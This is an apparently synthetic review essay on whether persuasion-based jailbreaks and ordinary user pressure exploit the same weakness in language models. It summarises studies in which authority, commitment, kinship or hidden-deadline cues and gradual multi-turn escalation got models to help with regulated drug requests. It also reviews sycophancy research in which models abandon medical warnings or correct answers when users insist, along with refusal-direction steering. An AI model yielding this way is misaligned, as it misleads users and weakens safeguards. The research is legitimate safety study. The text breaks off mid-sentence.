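# Persuasion-based jailbreaks and ordinary user pressure: do language models give way for the same reason?

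## Persuasion attacks, everyday pressure and what a shared cause would mean

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Companies turn them into chatbots by training them further to follow instructions, but also to decline some requests, such as help with a weapon, and to correct some mistakes, such as a false claim about a vaccine or a plan that would hurt the user. This training works only in part, and users can overcome it with plain language. Some do so deliberately, with prompts that borrow techniques from the psychology of persuasion. Others do so without meaning to, when they insist, plead or compliment the model and it drops advice it should have kept.

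Security researchers mostly study deliberate attacks, which they call jailbreaks. A largely separate literature covers sycophancy, the models' habit of pleasing users. If both come from one weakness, training a model to please less should also make it harder to attack. If they do not, developers have two problems to fix and can infer little about one from a good score on the other.

### One warning, four users

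*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) includes a dataset example in which a user who has taken sertraline, a common antidepressant, for nine months and feels well asks whether it is all right simply to stop. The dataset gives two possible replies. The good one warns that stopping suddenly can cause unpleasant symptoms and bring the depression back, and advises the user to plan a gradual reduction with the prescribing doctor. The bad one congratulates the user and tells them to go ahead. Doctors agree that the first reply is right. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Stopping antidepressants* warns of withdrawal and relapse after a sudden stop, and the NHS's *Stopping or coming off antidepressants* advises lowering the dose slowly, normally over several weeks or months.

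The warning is a safety position, meaning a refusal, warning or correction that the model should keep because giving it up could cause harm. The first user, who asks plainly, gets the warning. Suppose a second user claims to be a consultant psychiatrist, says new guidelines have dropped gradual reduction, and asks the model to confirm that patients can stop overnight. A third offers no credentials or new facts but keeps asking the same question with rising irritation. A fourth tells the model that it understands them better than any doctor has, and begs it to say yes. Sertraline works the same way in all four conversations, so a model that warns the first user but gives permission to any of the others has responded to something other than the pharmacology.

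A model refuses when it declines to help with a request it judges harmful, rather than only adding a warning. It might refuse, for example, if the supposed psychiatrist asked for a leaflet telling patients to quit overnight. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to obtain help that the model refuses when asked plainly. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) defines success formally, with f as the model, x as the plain request and x′ as a rewritten version of it. The rewriting succeeds if f(x) is not in the set of unsafe responses but f(x′) is. An attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests for which it succeeds.

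A persuasion-based jailbreak makes its request in ordinary language, using a technique of human influence such as authority or commitment. The false psychiatrist with the leaflet is an example. Many other jailbreaks rely on odd formats, invented characters or strings of nonsense. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested classic principles of persuasion on three reasoning models in 126,000 conversations.

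The irritated user and the pleading one both apply ordinary user pressure, which is insistence, emotional appeals, flattery or displeasure from someone who is not trying to defeat the model's safeguards. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) suggests testing it by varying factors such as the user's confidence and social status, emotional urgency, implied reward or punishment, and repeated disagreement. A model's response is sycophantic when it puts the user's approval or stated view ahead of accuracy or sound judgment. Besides plain agreement, *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts replies that build on a flawed premise, as when the model helps the sertraline user choose a day to stop, and replies whose praise or comfort misleads. Kindness alone does not count, since a model can say it is glad the user feels better and still give the warning.

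Capitulation, which is narrower than sycophancy, means dropping a position under pressure without a relevant new reason. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for nearly the same thing in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, 30 times per choice, and kept a choice only if at least 80% of a model's answers agreed. Then they opened a fresh conversation in which the user stated the opposite preference and gave no argument. Models reversed themselves in between 5% and 56% of responses. Both sides of each choice were defensible, so the figures measure how easily models reverse a firm opinion. They don't directly measure how easily models give up positions that protect somebody from harm.

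The false psychiatrist doesn't fit this definition well. A credential and a new guideline would be relevant reasons if they were real, so a model that changes its answer because of them has been deceived, which is not quite the same as giving in to pressure.

### Intent, content and the number of turns

Discussions of "pressure" often conflate who is asking, what they want and how long they persist. The usual dividing line between attacks and everyday pressure is the user's intent. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), for example, defines jailbreaking as a deliberate and adversarial attempt to obtain unsafe content. Intent matters a good deal for blame and policy, but it cannot explain the model's behavior, because the model receives only text. If a real psychiatrist and someone pretending to be one type identical words, the model performs the same computation on them. The formal condition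 given above does not mention intent either, so a desperate patient whose message turns a refusal into unsafe help meets it without knowing it exists. Comparing attacks with everyday pressure therefore means comparing two kinds of text, which overlap because liars and real nurses can both claim authority.

A user can also apply the same pressure to get harmful help (the leaflet), a false statement (that sertraline causes no withdrawal symptoms) or approval of a bad plan (stopping tomorrow). To resist, a model has to recognize harm in the first case, keep to a fact in the second and give a candid but unwelcome opinion in the third. A model good at one of these may not be good at the others, yet studies often pool them. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) collected sycophantic answers across seven kinds of conflict, including bad plans, false premises, faulty reasoning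 and harmful requests. That is reasonable if sycophancy is one broad trait. But any internal marker of sycophancy drawn from that mixture already partly reflects refusal, so a later finding that the two are related would be partly a result of the choice of answers.

A typical jailbreak test sends a single message, whereas a person who insists needs several. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) contains 600 five-turn dialogues in which a patient holds an unsafe medical belief and presses the model to accept it. Across 20 models, 5.9% of answers to the opening question agreed with the unsafe belief. That share rose to 58.5% after the patient appealed to personal experience. It fell to 39.0% when the patient cited friends and family, though nearly half of the answers at that point were too vague to count as safe or unsafe. It then rose to 73.4% when the patient cited articles and videos, and to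 75.7% when the patient demanded agreement outright.

A single-turn test would have found these models mostly safe. It is less clear what made them give way over a longer dialogue, because each kind of pressure always came at the same point. Joy and Farhan therefore shuffled the order for six models. Five of the six agreed unsafely somewhat less often, but for every one of the six except GPT-5.4-Mini, more than 80% of conversations still contained at least one unsafe answer. Order therefore explains some of the effect, but not most of it. Most of the 20 models were open-weight ones of modest size, and GPT-5.4-Mini, the best of them, agreed unsafely in 21.9% of all its answers, so the average is a poor guide to the strongest current systems. The dialogues also show how little separates everyday pressure from a persuasion attack, since the stubborn patient appeals to what other people do and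 to outside authorities, both standard persuasion techniques.

### What experts count as sycophancy

A further difficulty is that the word "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors by whether the model defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers dealt with open deference on questions that have a checkable answer, while only one dealt with deference in which the model quietly lowers its standards to protect the user's sense of competence.

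They then surveyed 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. Of the 106, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about what it is. Each expert rated 24 descriptions of model behavior on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The average over all 106 gave a very stable ranking, with a reliability of 0.960 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, which means that less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviors and the rest came from the experts.

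The highest-ranked case was the one closest to capitulation, in which a model switches from a correct to an incorrect answer after the user pushes back. Experts recognized deference to a user's position whether it was open (average rating 1.13) or hidden (1.20). They recognized behavior toward the user as a person only when it was blatant, as with unwarranted praise (1.74) but not deferential language (0.21). Two thirds of the respondents worked in the United States and most were academics, so people in industry might judge these cases differently.

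The disagreement affects how models are ranked. Ye and colleagues point to two tests of sycophancy, one based on factual rebuttals and the other on social validation. One test ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model, and the other ranks it as the least. The survey also omits a case that matters for the comparison with jailbreaks, since none of its 24 descriptions shows a model dropping its refusal of a harmful request because the user pressed it. Whether experts would call that sycophancy is unknown.

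### Activations and directions

Some researchers try to avoid the trouble with words by looking inside the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each list. Researchers can treat each list as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a line in this space along which some trait or behavior varies.

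Researchers usually find a direction by taking a difference of means. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, followed the earlier work that discovered the refusal direction. They recorded the activations at the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, averaged each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Researchers find a sycophancy direction in the same way, by contrasting sycophantic with independent answers or prompts.

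A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that two harmful prompts produce the activations (5, 4) and (7, 6), which average (6, 5), and that two harmless prompts produce (1, 1) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives a refusal direction of length one, r = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that the activations average (2, 7) for sycophantic answers and (6, 4) for independent ones. The difference is (−4, 3), which also has length 5, so the sycophancy direction is s = (−0.8, 0.6).

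Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions point the same way, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). For directions of length one, it is the sum of the products of matching coordinates:

0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.28

The angle between the two directions is about 106 degrees, which in two dimensions is only slightly more than a right angle. It would mean more in 4,096 dimensions, where random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with cosines of around 0.016 in size. In Zhong and Li's measurements, no cosine with a random direction exceeded 0.045. However, comparison with random directions is a lenient test, because the activations of real text occupy a small part of the space, so directions computed from two unrelated contrasts may also overlap somewhat. Comparison with the direction of some other trait would be a stricter control.

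Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs: h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. The average harmful prompt, at (6, 5), has a position along the refusal direction of 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8, against 2.8 for the average harmless prompt. Adding five units of the sycophancy direction moves it to (2, 8) and lowers its position along the refusal direction to 6.4. This weakens the refusal signal by 1.4, but the drop would have to be 5 to match the average harmless prompt. The drop is small because the cosine between the two directions is −0.28, so steering toward sycophancy moves the activation mostly at right angles to the refusal direction.

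Ablation removes a direction by subtracting from each activation its component along that direction: h′ = h − (h · r)r. In the example, the average harmful prompt, (6, 5), and the average harmless prompt, (2, 2), both become (−0.24, 0.32), so no later part of the model can process them differently. Ablation therefore tests whether a behavior depends on the direction, whereas steering tests whether the direction can change the behavior.

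A difference of means can mix several traits into one direction, since sycophantic answers may also be longer, warmer or less hedged. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these traits. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few components, called features, chosen from a large set. Wang and colleagues allowed at most 50 features to be active per token. They had each of three Qwen models write a sycophantic and an independent answer to the same 1,400 requests, and chose the feature whose average activity differed most between the two. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can use for steering. In the smallest model, adding the chosen feature's direction turned 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 57.4% of initially sycophantic answers objective. The feature clearly influences sycophancy,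 but it may also capture refusal, because harmful requests were among the seven kinds of conflict.

### Three hypotheses

The simplest explanation is that models have one general tendency to accommodate the user, which flattery, insistence and persuasion attacks all trigger. Wang and colleagues test the hypothesis that some harmful compliance may reflect excessive accommodation, and not only a shortage of refusal examples in training. This fits an older explanation of jailbreaks, "competing objectives", in which attacks work by setting the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) also treats both failures as one problem, in which an irrelevant cue changes an answer that the model gets right without it. However, both failures could fit that description and still have different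 causes inside the model.

Factual sycophancy may come from giving too much weight to claims in the prompt, rather than from accommodating the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attached false claims to factual questions and varied who made them. Four frontier models followed apparently credible outside sources far more often than they followed the user, and it made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time; for Claude Opus 5 the figures were 21% and 27%. This explanation would fit the false psychiatrist well, because a claimed credential looks like evidence, but it fits the pleading user less well, because begging provides no information about sertraline.

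The second hypothesis is that there are two separate failures. Recognizing a harmful request and resisting a compliment are different skills, and a model could lack either. The other half of the older explanation of jailbreaks, summarized in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), supports this view. It holds that safety training sometimes fails to extend to areas where the model is otherwise capable. A model that complies with a cleverly worded request because it never detected the harm has not given in to pressure. Sycophancy itself may also be more than one failure. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that deferring to users on facts shares a mechanism with overpraising their work or validating their moral views.

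The third hypothesis is that different kinds of pressure act through different processes in the model but converge on a later stage, which determines whether the model acts on what it has already worked out. Zhong and Li give the clearest reason to take this seriously. They steered Llama-3.1-8B toward a "compliant" persona. The persona direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so by the arithmetic above, adding it should not cancel refusal directly. Yet the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. When they removed the persona direction at layer 22, two layers after adding it, the refusal rate returned to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect.

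The result calls for some caution because more than half of the steered responses were incoherent rather than harmful, and the persona came from instructions to be compliant rather than from a user's pleading. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work that traced sycophancy to late layers, which override a correct answer already present in the model. It remains open whether the two late stages are the same.

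The hypotheses make different predictions for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | One tendency to accommodate | Two separate failures | Different routes, common late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt experiments | Models that yield most to flattery and insistence also yield most to persuasion attacks | A model's score on one says little about its score on the other | Models differ in which techniques work on them, but a weak late stage shows up under all of them |
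| Angles between directions | The sycophancy direction points clearly against the refusal direction | The two are no closer than directions for unrelated traits | Little overlap early on; any convergence comes in late layers |
| Interventions on a running model | Less sycophancy means more refusal, whichever kind of pressure is present | Changing one leaves the other alone, apart from what a random direction also does | A late intervention restores refusal under both kinds of pressure; an early one helps with only one |
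| Training | Training against either failure reduces both | Improvement does not carry over | Improvement carries over only if training changes the common stage |

Some of these predictions are weak tests of a shared cause, because general capability can make two scores rise and fall together across models. Jiang and colleagues found that more capable models reversed their opinions less often. However, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* reports earlier findings that stronger models can be more susceptible to persuasion attacks than weaker ones. These opposite trends would be evidence against a single tendency, but the findings come from different generations of models and quite different tests. Only testing the same models under both kinds of pressure can settle the question.

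Angles between directions have the opposite weakness, because they are informative only when the cosine is far from zero. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that sycophancy directions point against the refusal direction, and that the more a direction opposes refusal, the more steering with it raises attack success. This favors some connection between sycophancy and refusal. If the directions had been at right angles, the second and third hypotheses would both have remained possible, because a later layer can combine two signals that do not overlap earlier. The connection may not be specific to sycophancy, though. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) isolated the part of a steering direction that damages safety for three behaviors and found those parts similar though not identical, so steering toward many traits may weaken refusal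 through much the same component.

Interventions and training come closer to testing causes, provided that researchers measure refusal of harmful requests made both plainly and with an appeal to trust the user. A model may refuse the first and comply with the second. The first hypothesis, read strictly, predicts that reducing sycophancy improves refusal in both conditions. A weaker version predicts an improvement only under pressure, which makes it hard to distinguish from the hypothesis of a common late stage. Irpan and colleagues offer another kind of test. They trained models against both sycophancy and jailbreaks with two methods, one acting on the model's outputs and the other on its activations. The methods did equally well against sycophancy, but the one that acts on outputs did better against jailbreaks. That difference would be unexpected if both failures came from one tendency with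 one mechanism.

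## Experiments with persuasion techniques and harmful requests

Early research on jailbreaks mostly looked for technical tricks. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked whether the arguments and appeals people use on one another would also work. They compiled 40 persuasion techniques, grouped into 13 strategies, from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. The techniques include logical argument, expert endorsement, compliments and favors, as well as threats, false promises and lies about who is asking. They did not count fictional scenes and role-play as persuasion, because such prompts give the model unusual instructions rather than trying to persuade it.

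Zeng and colleagues then trained a copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to rewrite any harmful request using any technique on the list. Their first test used 42 requests from 14 categories of prohibited use, with 20 rewritings for each request and technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. An ordinary GPT-3.5 refused every plain request but complied with some persuasive versions in all 14 categories. Logical appeals and claims of endorsement by an authority worked best, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats mostly failed. The best technique also depended on the request. Logical appeals were much better at obtaining unauthorized legal advice than political campaign material, while the reverse was true of appeals to negative emotion.

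The second test measured how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewriter on 230 prompts that had worked, then tried all 40 techniques on each of 50 harmful requests, using a fresh conversation every time, until one succeeded. They allowed up to ten trials, each a full run through the list. Within ten trials, attacks succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2 and GPT-4 and 94% of requests to GPT-3.5. Within three, they succeeded on 68% for Llama-2, 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5. Two Claude models from Anthropic gave unsafe help with none of the requests.

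Ten trials amount to as many as 400 prompts per request. If every prompt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n prompts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 400 independent prompts, a success probability of only p = 0.63% per prompt would be enough for a 92% success rate. Real prompts are not independent, and some techniques worked far more often than that in the first test. Still, the 92% figure describes an attacker who can use software to make many attempts, and it is a poor guide to how often a single persuasive message works. The experiments compared persuasive prompts with plain requests and other attacks, so longer or more detailed wording could also explain part of the effect.

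### Calling the user a jerk

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested how a single persuasive cue in one prompt affects whether a model complies. The cues used seven principles of persuasion formulated by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. The pilot consisted of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Half asked the model to insult the user, and half asked how to make lidocaine, a regulated anesthetic. For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context, and ran each version 1,000 times per request. Another model judged, yes or no, whether GPT-4o mini had complied.

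The insult request is a harmless example of how the pairs work. To test authority, the user claims that Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer, has promised that the model will help, and then asks it to "call me a jerk." In the control, the user attributes the promise to Jim Smith, who knows nothing about AI. The model complied 32% of the time with Smith's name and 72% with Ng's. To test commitment, the user first asks for a milder insult, "bozo." Once the model had called the user a bozo, it always agreed to "jerk," compared with 19% of the time when the user asked for "jerk" straight away. Across both requests and all seven principles, compliance rose from 33.3% in the controls to 72.0% with persuasion.

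Compliance varied widely among the control prompts, none of which contained the principle being tested. It ranged from 2% to 90% for the insult request and from 1% to almost 100% for the lidocaine request. Incidental differences in wording could therefore affect compliance more than the principles did on average. For the lidocaine request, praise could barely increase compliance because its control prompt already obtained help 99.9% of the time.

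The effect was smaller when Meincke and colleagues tested more requests. In 70,000 conversations with three more insults and two more drugs, persuasion raised compliance by about 28 percentage points. They also tested GPT-4o, a larger model, on 49 combinations of request and principle. The model always complied with the control in 12 of them and never complied with either version in 10. In the rest, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

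### Borderline requests and three newer models

For their 2026 study, Meincke and colleagues started from US government lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, measured how often models helped with each one, and kept only those in the middle range, because researchers can learn little about persuasion from requests that a model always refuses or always grants. From these they took one substance in each of six categories, such as opioids, stimulants and anabolic steroids. They ran every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions of the prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, are smaller members of their families, and all three reason in writing before answering. The choice of substances makes the test sensitive, but the results apply to borderline requests and not to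 those that models refuse most firmly.

Because newer models often hedge, the researchers replaced the yes-or-no judgment with three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance, an answer that named the chemicals but withheld quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and a substantive procedure with such details counted as full compliance. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a model did the scoring and that its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters, who checked 70 conversations.

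Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Dolan reports that these figures count any degree of compliance, so they group incomplete outlines with usable recipes. The table gives the percentages for each principle in both Wharton studies, first for the control prompt and then for the persuasive one.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | Pilot, insult | Pilot, lidocaine | 2026, six substances |
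|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier request that the model grants first | 19 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Unity | A family tie or a sense of closeness | 2 → 47 | 30 → 54 | 23 → 45 |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 90 → 96 | 1 → 18 | 57 → 76 |
| Authority | A famous expert | 32 → 72 | 5 → 95 | 25 → 35 |
| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 13 → 85 | 48 → 77 | 54 → 63 |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 19 → 26 |
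| Reciprocity | A more generous favor to the model | 12 → 23 | 85 → 92 | 24 → 31 |

The rise in 2026 appeared in all 21 combinations of model and principle and was statistically significant in 19, so it did not depend on one company's training. Some individual increases were much larger than the average. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request about a steroid rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking changed from a stranger to "your sister."

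Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, and the table supports this warning. Scarcity raised compliance with the insult request by 72 percentage points in the pilot but by only 9 in 2026, when the researchers tested it with a different prompt on different models. Authority raised compliance with the lidocaine request by 90 points in the pilot, compared with a 10-point increase in the later study.

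Another problem is that some of the controls included more than the plain request. In the example that Meincke and colleagues published for commitment, the control is the question alone, and it got at least partial help 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for unity, authority, reciprocity and liking got it 45%, 35%, 31% and 26% of the time. If the published example is typical, these four of the seven persuasive prompts did no better than simply asking. The scenes and preambles they shared with their controls had apparently made the models more cautious, and the persuasive cue then offset some or most of the resulting drop in compliance. Matched controls are the right comparison for testing whether a cue matters, but a jailbreak has to do better than the plain request, and only commitment, social proof and scarcity clearly did.

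### Stories, interfaces and claims of fact

Several of the 2026 conditions would not strike most people as persuasion. In the published examples for authority and unity, the model plays a chemistry student in a short scene, and a famous scientist or the student's sister asks the question. In the controls, a stranger asks it. Everything else in the scene stays the same, so the comparison shows that it matters who asks. However, a model that helps the sister may only be continuing the story plausibly, because a student would probably explain more to a sister than to a stranger. In that case the prompt works as fiction, which Zeng and colleagues deliberately kept separate from persuasion.

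*Foot In The Door* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) similarly sorts jailbreaks into those that change the model's role, those that change the apparent nature of the question (by presenting it as fiction, science or a program to simulate), and those that apply outside pressure through emotion or a moral emergency. Only the last group resembles the user who begs for permission to stop taking sertraline. The unity prompt in the Wharton pilot also fits this group, since the user told the model directly that it understood them and felt like family. The prompt raised compliance by 44 points for the insult request and 25 for the lidocaine request, but on a small model from 2024.

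In the 2026 scarcity condition, the request was written as data sent to a piece of software, and the persuasive version included a status line implying that the system was about to restart. Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro told Dolan that they had buried the deadline among dull technical details because newer models became suspicious of open time pressure. A cue that works only when the model does not notice it differs considerably from a user saying they are in a hurry.

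Social proof raises a different doubt, because a claim that students commonly study a synthesis would, if true, be evidence that the question is innocent. A model that becomes more helpful when given this claim may be judging the request's risk sensibly from false information, much as it would when a user falsely claims to be a psychiatrist. Appeals to authority can work in the same way.

Apart from these cases, the user most plainly tries to win the model's goodwill in the liking and reciprocity conditions. These had the smallest effects in the 2026 study, at about 7 points each. If models had a single tendency to accommodate, flattery should be an effective attack, so the small effects are evidence against that hypothesis, but only weak evidence. The praise in the published example is a single sentence about how clearly the model explains chemistry, and some models recognized the tactic.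 One wrote in its reasoning trace that "the user is trying to butter me up." Meincke and Shapiro say that compliance falls steeply when a model detects a tactic. A model could therefore respond to praise in general and still resist praise that comes with a request for a controlled drug.

### Prior agreement

Commitment had the largest effect in 2026 and the most reliable one in the pilot's additional tests. Psychologists call it the foot-in-the-door technique, after experiments in the 1960s in which people who had agreed to display a small road-safety sign became much more willing to put up a large one. The usual explanation is that people want to be consistent with what they have already done.

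Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, had a model without safety training rewrite 520 harmful requests in seven ways, one for each of Cialdini's principles, and sent the results to six open models as single messages. They ranked the principles for each model by how much harmful information the answers contained. Commitment came fifth or sixth out of seven on every model. In a single message the user can only appeal to consistency, whereas in the Wharton experiments the model had actually granted an earlier request. The contrast suggests that commitment works mainly through the model's earlier reply rather than the user's appeal to consistency.

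The rankings differed enough between models that Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam describe each model as having a persuasive "fingerprint". Scarcity came first on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 but sixth on Microsoft's Phi-4. Authority came first on Phi-4 and Gemma 3, and unity came first on DeepSeek-R1. Authority came last on Llama 3, and reciprocity came last on the other five models. A single model wrote all the persuasive prompts, so a principle may also have ranked low because that model wrote poor prompts for it.

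Their success rates need a correction for the number of attempts, because a request counted as a success if any of its seven rewritings worked, while the plain version had only one try. On Phi-4, success rose from 0.8% to 29.4%. By the formula above, repeating the plain request seven times could have raised the rate to about 5% at most, so persuasive wording must have contributed. On Llama 3, success rose from 20.0% to 45.8%. Repetition alone could account for that result, since with seven independent tries at 20%, at least one would succeed 79% of the time.

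Attacks that escalate over several turns succeed much more often. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-In-The-Door*, began with harmless questions and moved in small steps toward a harmful one. They succeeded on an average of 94% of 100 requests across seven models, including 88% on GPT-4o, allowing three attempts per request and needing about 16 queries for each. The 2024 attack by Wang and colleagues, also gradual, averaged 83.9% on eight models. It succeeded on 68% of requests to Claude 2 and 83% to Claude Instant. Two other automated attacks had failed completely on both models, as had Zeng and colleagues' single persuasive messages on slightly earlier versions. A model can evidently resist 40 kinds of persuasion in one message and still comply after gradual escalation, which is hard to explain if both methods exploit the same weakness to the same degree.

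These figures measure more than commitment, because both methods also reword or subdivide the request after a refusal, and Wang and colleagues' worked example uses a fictional story. *PsychJail* (2026) goes further by training an attacker to choose among 40 techniques from turn to turn. The attacker's average success rate across four models was 87.3%.

It is also doubtful that a model has given in to pressure when it follows its own earlier answer. A language model predicts each reply from the whole conversation, so a detailed answer to a similar question serves as an example for the next reply, even if the model has no desire to seem consistent. In the commitment condition, the model has not yet refused, so it has no stated position to abandon, unlike a model that warns a patient and then withdraws the warning. Researchers would need to examine the model's activations, not just its behavior,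 to tell whether the earlier answer makes the new request look less harmful or only makes refusal less likely.

### Asking for too much first

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. The requester asks for something excessive, is turned down, and then asks for what they actually wanted. In the original field experiment with people, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%, though later reviews found a smaller effect. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested it on nine commercial models. Zeng and colleagues' list includes the technique, but only as a way of wording a single message, whereas Jordan's models refused an initial request before receiving the second.

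Each of Jordan's 60 questions asked the model for its opinion on which institution of a certain type most deserved some criticism. The excessive version demanded that the model rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct, and insult anyone who disagreed. Each model received the smaller question ten times under each of four conditions: on its own, after refusing the excessive version, after answering a harmless factual question, and after refusing an excessive request on an unrelated subject.

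Refusing a larger request first made some models more likely to answer and others less likely. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request, and the rates for three other Anthropic models rose by between 14 and 26 percentage points. The rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 29.8% to 13.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change.

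The unrelated refusal helps explain the split. On Opus 5 it raised compliance by 16.8 points, so about 20 of the 36.5 points came from retreating to a smaller version of the same request. On Haiku 4.5 it lowered compliance by 30.5 points, and the retreat recovered about half of that drop. All nine models complied at least slightly more after a related refusal than after an unrelated one, but they differed in how they reacted to having just refused something.

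Jordan proposes that models stay consistent with their own previous turn. A model that has refused to present a ranking as objective fact can still offer a tentative opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has refused to provide instructions would contradict itself by providing fewer of them. The results for requests from public safety tests fit this idea, since no model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less. Jordan also rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them on all four attempts, which shows that the refusals depended on what the answer would provide and not on the topic.

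The same idea would explain why prior agreement is so effective, since a model that has just given one set of instructions can continue the pattern with another. An extra turn alone would not produce the effect, because in Jordan's tests, answering a harmless factual question first made every model less willing to give its opinion, by 17.8 points on average. On the same version of GPT-5 mini, the Wharton commitment prompts raised compliance from 32.7% to 65.8%, while starting with an excessive request added an insignificant 5.2 points. The two experiments used different requests, so this comparison is only approximate.

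### Human text and human feedback

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they think training is the most likely reason. Models learn from large amounts of human writing in which people defer to experts, return favors and help their relatives, so similar cues in a prompt make a cooperative reply more likely. Human raters then reward polite and helpful answers, which reinforces this tendency.

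Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if a survey of people recommends it, while a survey of AIs has no effect. This seems to support the part about human writing. But the social-proof prompts in their pilot cited AIs, not people. GPT-4o mini complied with the lidocaine request 18% of the time when told that 92% of language models had complied, and 1% of the time when the control prompt put the figure at 8%. Either that model differed from the ones they had in mind, or it matters less than they suggest whether people or AIs were surveyed.

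The door-in-the-face results are harder to explain as imitation of people. In people, the technique has a small but fairly reliable positive effect. All the large models learn from much the same kinds of text, so if imitation were the main cause, they should at least respond in the same direction. Jordan's results instead vary by company and model family, which points to what developers do after the initial training. Zeng and colleagues had similarly suggested a link between Claude's resistance and its training with feedback from another AI. The effects in the pilot were also much larger than those seen in people, about ten times the size typical of social science experiments.

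The human feedback part of the explanation matters most for the comparison with everyday pressure, because a habit of pleasing raters could produce both sycophancy and weak refusals. To test this, researchers would have to give one model the same prompts before and after it was trained on feedback. The two Wharton studies and Jordan's study all used finished commercial models, in which the effects of human text and human feedback are already mixed.

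## Experiments with insistence, emotional appeals and flattery

Researchers usually measure everyday pressure by letting a model answer a question correctly, having a simulated user disagree without giving a good reason, and recording whether the model changes its answer. The disputed answer is more often a fact or a piece of advice than a refusal. The user's messages come from either a fixed script or another language model playing a stubborn person.

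### Counting changes of side

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON-Bench, a test made up of 500 scripted conversations with five user messages each. In 100 of them, the model has to defend one side of a debate question, and the user repeats the same statement of disagreement four times without giving an argument. Another 200 begin with a question that takes a stereotype for granted, and the remaining 200 begin with a question that contains a false premise. In both of these groups, the user changes tactics from turn to turn. In the stereotype conversations, the user cites personal experience, then other people's experience, then an article or statistic, and finally human nature.

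GPT-4o judges every reply. Let yₜ be 1 if reply t holds the expected position and 0 if it does not, with the replies numbered from 0 to 4. Each conversation then gets two scores:

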